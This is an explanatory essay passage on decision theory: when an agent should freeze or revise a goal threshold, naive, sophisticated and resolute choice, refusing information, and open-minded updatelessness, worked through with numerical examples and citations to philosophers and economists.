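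The reason the men lowered their goals matters when deciding whether to freeze a threshold. In most earlier experiments on goal revision, people had already started a task and received feedback. Kaiser and colleagues report that people in those studies typically raised their goals after success and lowered them after failure. Such a change may be a sensible response to new information about what is achievable, or it may be an excuse. In the counting experiment, the men revised their goals before the main work began, and Kaiser and colleagues found no sign that surprises about their free time or the task explained the cuts. The early goal seems to have helped against temptation, but the experiment is not a reason to ignore new information.

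Not every man needed the help, either. Of those who could revise, 45% lowered their goal, 36% kept it and 19% raised it. A man who wants the same thing on the day as he did five days earlier gains no self-control by freezing his goal, and he couldn't change it if he learned something important. Similarly, if the saver had no present bias, her best floor would let her spend up to 67, the most she would ever want to spend, so it would make no difference.

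## Whether the agent will keep to its threshold

Nearly two thirds of the Danish men who could revise their goals did so five days after setting them. An agent who freezes a threshold today may also want a different one when she has to act on it. If she foresees this, she may avoid anything that could change her threshold, including useful news.

### Three responses to the same news

Suppose a woman needs 100 and has two options. Option A pays 100 for certain. Option B has a 30% chance of paying 1,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Before she chooses, she can call a friend who has been talking to people in her position. There is a 50% chance he will tell her that 100 is easy to get and that others are making 1,000. The news doesn't change what she needs or what A and B pay, but 100 starts to seem too little to her, and her threshold jumps to 1,000. Since A can't reach 1,000, she takes B. If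 he has no such news, she takes A.

Judged by her original threshold, her chance of success if she rings him is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

If she doesn't ring, she takes A and is certain to succeed.

Whether the agent keeps to her threshold depends on how she deals with her own changes of mind. A naive chooser does whatever seems best at each point, without asking what she will want later. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. A resolute chooser picks the plan that seems best at the start and carries it out even if she comes to prefer something else. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, traces the first two types to the economist Robert Strotz in 1956 and the third to the philosopher Edward McClennen.

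| Chooser | Rings the friend | If 100 turns out to be easy | Chance of at least 100 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | yes | switches to B | 65% | 200 |
| Sophisticated | no | doesn't find out, takes A | 100% | 100 |
| Resolute | yes | keeps A | 100% | 100 |

The sophisticated chooser would even pay to stay ignorant. If she had 5 in cash and the friend was about to ring her, she would pay all 5 to stop the call, because she would still end up with 100.

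In this case she misses nothing useful, since she was already certain of getting 100. But suppose two dealers offer option A, only one of them will pay, and she can guess which one with 80% accuracy. The friend knows which one will pay. If she could trust herself to keep her threshold at 100, ringing the friend would raise her chance of success from 80% to 100%. Since she can't, ringing him would lower it to 65%, so she guesses. An agent who foresees that her threshold will move can therefore miss useful information as well as lose money.

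The naive chooser looks much better in the last column of the table. If the woman needs 100 to pay a bill, switching to B is a mistake. But if 100 was only a rough guess at what she could hope for, and she values every unit of money equally, B is worth 300 to her and A only 100. In that case, a resolute chooser who stays with A after the news misses the better option, which the naive chooser takes.

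### The dispute over refusing information

Decision theorists have argued about refusals of information since the 1980s, but mostly about agents whose aims stay the same. Wakker (1988) argued in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates the independence axiom, but satisfies the other standard axioms and foresees her own choices, will sometimes turn down free information.

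One example is the agent who bought a ticket on a coin toss because its risk was within her 10% limit. Once the coin had landed heads, the gamble was too risky and she wanted a sure 100 instead. If she has to choose between the gamble and the sure 100 before the toss, she picks the gamble. If she sees the coin first, she ends up with 100 whichever way it lands, so she would rather choose without seeing it.

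Wakker took this as an argument for the independence axiom, because he thought a good theory of rational choice should never recommend refusing free information. But he assumed that the information wouldn't change the agent's needs or desires, which isn't true for the woman with the friend. She satisfies the independence axiom both before and after the call, since each time she maximises her chance of reaching a threshold. She refuses to ring because the call would change her threshold, and that change also puts her outside the scope of Good's theorem.

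The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that agents who violate the axiom can avoid such refusals by taking into account the risks they have already run. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) retells his example of a mother with one gift and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin asks for another, since his mother prefers a toss to giving either child the gift outright. She refuses because he has already had his chance.

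The agent with the 10% limit could reason the same way. After the coin lands heads, she can still count the chance she had of getting tails, so she can keep the gamble as part of a plan whose overall risk is 10%. She then has no reason to avoid seeing the coin. This works because she still judges whole plans by the same standard. But the woman who rings her friend changes her standard, and remembering past risks won't restore the old one.

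Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, consider it absurd to refuse information because one dislikes unknown odds. They accept that a smoker may sensibly throw away his cigarettes, because he can't reason his craving away. But they see a person's way of handling uncertainty as a model she has built, and think she should change it if it makes her avoid evidence.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replied that someone who refuses information may still value it but give it up to keep control of her later choices. If she could commit to any plan, information would never hurt her, because she could commit to ignoring it. The woman who has to pick a dealer faces this trade-off. The friend's information is worth 20 percentage points to her, but she would lose 35 because she couldn't keep to her threshold, so she doesn't ring him. If her own guess were right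 only 60% of the time, the information would be worth 40 points and she would ring.

Siniscalchi also doubts that anyone can separate cravings from judgments as Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose, since both depend on processes in the brain. It is hard to say whether a craving or a judgment makes the woman's threshold jump to 1,000. If she can reason herself out of the jump by remembering that she only needs 100, she should ring her friend and then remind herself of that. If the jump is more like envy and she knows that reasoning won't help, she may have to avoid the call.

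Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, gives another defence of people who dislike unknown odds. Suppose an investor expects to find out whether a new drug performs as well as usual, and someone offers to tell her whether it performs badly. Hill shows that she loses nothing by accepting if she will still learn what she expected to. She may refuse if the offer would replace that information, but then it isn't really free, because she has to give up what she would have learned.

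Hill assumes that the investor's utility function stays the same, so the argument doesn't cover the woman whose threshold jumps. She could ring her friend without giving up any other information, and she still has a reason not to. But Hill also argues that a decision tree should contain the contingencies the agent herself has in mind, not just those a theorist finds convenient, and this does apply to her. If she had never imagined hearing such news, she had no plan for it, so she wouldn't be failing to carry out her plan by changing her threshold.

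### The case for being resolute

McClennen argues for resolute choice on the grounds that a sophisticated chooser ends up worse off because she doesn't trust herself. If the woman had 5 in cash, she would spend it to avoid the call and end up with 100, whereas a resolute woman would take the call, keep A and end up with 105.

McClennen compares a person's earlier and later selves to people who can gain by cooperating. After the call, the woman's later self wants 1,000 and would rather gamble on B. But neither 100 nor 105 meets her new threshold, and if she prefers more money when both amounts fall short, 105 is better. Both selves therefore do better if she is resolute than if she is sophisticated. According to Etchart-Vincent, McClennen thought resolute choice was feasible only when both selves could expect to benefit.

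The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a similar test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). Suppose two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. One helps the other with his harvest in return for a promise of help the following week. A week later, the farmer who was helped would rather stay at home. But even if he keeps his promise, he is better off than if they had never made the agreement, so Gauthier thinks he should keep it. By the same test, he should drop a plan if carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never adopted it.

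This test limits when an agent should keep a frozen threshold. The worker who searches forever for an offer of 0.80 when no offer exceeds 0.5 would have done better never to adopt that threshold, so by Gauthier's standard she should give it up, even if she had resolved to keep it.

But if the second farmer cares only about his own interests and nobody can punish him, he seems to have no reason to keep his promise once his own harvest is in. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule worship" for following a generally useful rule even when they knew that breaking it would do more good. Resolute choosers face the same objection. After the call, the woman has her friend's information and her 5 in cash, and she can't lose either by switching to B. If she now thinks B is better, it is hard to see why her earlier opinion should count for more than her present one.

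Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) sharpens the problem. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money in the morning, before you are due to drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and if you know this at midnight, you may be unable to form the intention at all. A resolute person would form it, collect the money and drink. Many philosophers think it is irrational to drink the toxin once you have the money.

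Keeping to a plan can also mean letting past costs affect a choice, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out. In their example, an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A woman can pay a fee to win 10 if someone draws a yellow ball. Whether or not she pays, if the ball isn't yellow she can bet on red or black to win 10. She judges each plan by the lowest average payoff it could have. If the fee is 3, her best plan is to pay it and bet on red, because she then wins with any of the 60 red or yellow balls. If the fee is 4, her best plan is not to pay and to bet on black. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she faces the same choice between red and black in both cases, but keeping to her plan means betting on red if she paid the fee and on black if she didn't.

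Siniscalchi shares some of their unease but finds nothing illogical in this, since a person who sticks to a plan has to let the past affect her choices. Bradley and Stefánsson report in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophisticated choice.

The charge of rule worship is strongest when the later judgment rests on better information. The house seller who learns about the railway station knows more than she did when she chose $15,000. The woman who rings her friend learns nothing new about A, B or her bill, so she has no more reason to trust her later judgment than her earlier one.

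### Binding oneself and relying on resolve

An agent who wants to keep a threshold can also arrange for something outside her to stop her from changing it, whether or not she later consents. Odysseus begged his crew to untie him, but they kept rowing. If he had relied on his own resolve, he would have had to go along with the plan while listening to the song.

Etchart-Vincent uses the story of Odysseus and the Sirens to compare the options. A naive Odysseus sails closer and wrecks his ship, while a sophisticated one avoids the coast and never hears the song. A resolute one listens and sails on by strength of will. In the story itself, Odysseus also hears the song, but he needs a rope and a crew. Someone who pays for this kind of help gives up money that a truly resolute person could have kept.

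Binding can also hold an agent to her plan when she has good reason to change it. Suppose the woman can sign a contract for option A before she rings her friend. If he tells her that others are making 1,000, the contract protects her from switching to B. But if he tells her that A won't pay, the contract stops her from switching even though B is now her only chance. The contract freezes her plan, whereas a resolution to aim for 100 would freeze only her threshold.

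How much she should trust her resolve depends on how likely each kind of news is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that her friend will say A won't pay, a 45% chance that he will say others are making 1,000, and a 45% chance that he has no news. With the contract, she succeeds 90% of the time. Without it, if *h* is the chance that her resolve holds when she hears about the others, her chance of success is

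$$0.45 + 0.45\,\bigl(h + 0.3(1 - h)\bigr) + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.615 + 0.315\,h$$

If her resolve never fails, this is 93%, which is better than the contract. But if *h* is below about 0.9, she should sign.

Some people strengthen their resolve by treating each choice as a precedent. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people make private rules and fear that one exception will lead to many more. Such rules work best if they draw a clear line, as a threshold can. "At least $15,000" leaves the house seller less room for excuses than "a fair price".

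The philosopher Jon Elster was more pessimistic. He pointed out that people can't reach some states of mind, such as sleep, by trying, and Etchart-Vincent considers whether resolve might be one of them. She thinks this objection goes too far, but reports that the few existing experiments suggest people tend to choose afresh at each step. In her view, people ought to be resolute, but sophisticated choice may be easier for them.

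### When a change of mind deserves a hearing

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman justified sticking to plans without asking people to act against their present judgment. People have limited time, and they need to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later. A plan helps with both only if they don't keep reconsidering it. Bratman thought that not reconsidering a plan on a particular occasion is generally rational if it reflects a habit that is reasonable for the person to have.

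On this view, the house seller who ignores a small change in local prices hasn't formed a new opinion about the best figure, so she isn't overruling her own judgment. But this doesn't help once she has reconsidered and concluded that $13,000 would be enough.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman suggested that people should also consider how they will later feel about their choice. Someone tempted to drink may expect to regret it tomorrow if she gives in, which is a reason to keep her resolution. Someone who declines the toxin after receiving the money can expect to be glad she did. This test separates the two cases well, but it is harder to apply to gambles. If the woman switches to B, she has a 30% chance of being delighted and a 70% chance of being sorry, so how she feels will depend on luck as well as on whether she chose wisely.

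The philosopher Richard Holton looks instead at what caused the change of mind. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes a resolution as an intention formed partly to withstand desires a person expects to have later. Temptation can change her beliefs as well as her desires, so that giving in comes to seem right. She therefore can't test a resolution just by asking whether she still agrees with it. Holton thinks it is generally reasonable to reconsider if unexpected circumstances have defeated the resolution's purpose, but not if she faces the temptation she made it to resist.

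How well does a distinction between evidence and temptation tell good threshold revisions from bad ones?

| What changes the threshold | Evidence or temptation? | Is it a good revision? |
|---|---|---|
| The house seller learns that a railway station is coming | evidence | yes, if $15,000 was her estimate of the house's worth |
| She is tired of viewings and decides that $13,000 will do | temptation | no, if she expected to get tired |
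| A buyer shows her only the four cheapest of ten recent sales | evidence | no |
| A woman who needs 100 for a bill hears that others are making 1,000 | evidence | no |
| A worker finds that each job interview exhausts her far more than she expected | both | probably |

The distinction handles the first two cases well. In the third, the seller responds to true information but fails to ask why the buyer chose those four sales. A defender of the distinction could say that she responded badly to the evidence, and that a better response would have left her threshold unchanged.

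The woman with the bill is a harder case because others really are making 1,000, so her beliefs may fit the evidence. But what others make has nothing to do with why she needs 100. As with the house seller's $15,000, good evidence justifies revising a figure only if it bears on the reason for that figure.

In the last case, tiredness is both a temptation and a piece of evidence. In a market where offers range from 0 to 1, the worker's best threshold was 0.80 because she thought each offer would cost her 0.02. If her exhaustion shows that the true cost is 0.08, her best threshold is

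$$1 - \sqrt{2 \times 0.08} = 0.60$$

If she had already allowed for the exhaustion when she chose 0.80, it is no reason to change the figure. But the exhaustion will probably feel much the same to her whether or not she had allowed for it, and a tired person may also overestimate how draining the next interview will be.

If the house seller wants to lower her price because she is tired, she is also likely to give herself another reason, perhaps the one house on her street that sold cheaply. She can guard against this by writing down why she chose $15,000 along with the figure. When she later feels like changing it, she can ask whether she would have accepted the new fact as a reason on the day she chose it.

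### Possibilities nobody foresaw

That question is harder to answer if the new fact is one she had never imagined. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what an agent should do when she learns such a fact after committing herself. They worry that advanced AI systems might rush to make commitments before thinking of everything relevant. Much like a resolute chooser, an "updateless" agent follows the policy that looks best from an earlier standpoint, whatever she has learned since.

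A closed-minded updateless agent ignores any new possibility and keeps to her plan. An open-minded one imagines being back at the start, but aware of the new possibility. She gives it the probability she thinks she should have given it then, and follows whichever policy still available to her is best from that starting point.

The house seller would conclude that she should have planned to ask for $15,000, or $25,000 if a railway station was coming, so she raises her threshold. If the woman with the bill had never thought of other people's earnings, she would conclude that those earnings shouldn't have affected her plan, and keep her threshold at 100. The proposal therefore separates two cases that the distinction between evidence and temptation groups together.

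*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* begins with a case where never updating looks expensive. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices, tosses a coin, and it lands against you. Omega then asks you for money. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid you a larger sum, but only if it predicted that you would pay now. The next week Omega asks again, using the same toss. Suppose it asks for 100 each time and would have paid 1,000. Judged from before the toss, agreeing to each deal is worth 450 on average, so if you keep judging from there, you pay every week even though you know the coin landed against you.

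Open-minded agents have their own difficulties, which Macé and colleagues illustrate with a game of Chicken. Alice and an opponent drive towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. He moves first and can predict what she will do. She gets −10 if they crash, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and 0 if only he swerves. She plans to dare no matter what he does, because an opponent who foresees this will swerve. But he dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be "crazy", meaning that he would dare no matter what she had planned.

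If she is closed-minded, she dares and they crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability *p* she should have given to a crazy opponent at the start. A plan to always dare would have been worth −10*p* on average, and a plan to swerve if he dares −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 0.1.

But an ordinary opponent can take advantage of this. If he foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, he can dare so that she thinks of them. She then gets −1, whereas if he had known she would never reconsider, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. The house seller is in a similar position when a buyer refuses to go above $11,000. The buyer may be unable to pay more, or he may be hoping she will think so.

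Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best from the revised starting point and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow that policy, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it. A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* on LessWrong objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that Alice doesn't give up expected value in the relevant sense when she changes her plan after learning of certain kinds of opponent.

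She still has to choose *p*, and a small difference can change her decision from daring at 0.09 to swerving at 0.11. She also has to estimate what she should have thought before he dared, even though she has just seen him do it. One proposal keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If the house seller thought a quick sale was twice as likely as a slow one, she would still think so after the idea of a railway station occurred to her. But the possibility of a station may be a reason to expect a quick sale, and the rule doesn't determine how likely a station is.

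Macé and colleagues also leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. This matters because a threshold can express what an agent wants as well as what she believes is achievable. Suppose the woman with the bill rings her friend and her threshold jumps to 1,000. If she then uses the new threshold to judge what she should have planned at the start, she will conclude that she should have aimed for 1,000. To keep her threshold at 100, she has to judge the plan by what she wanted when she made it.
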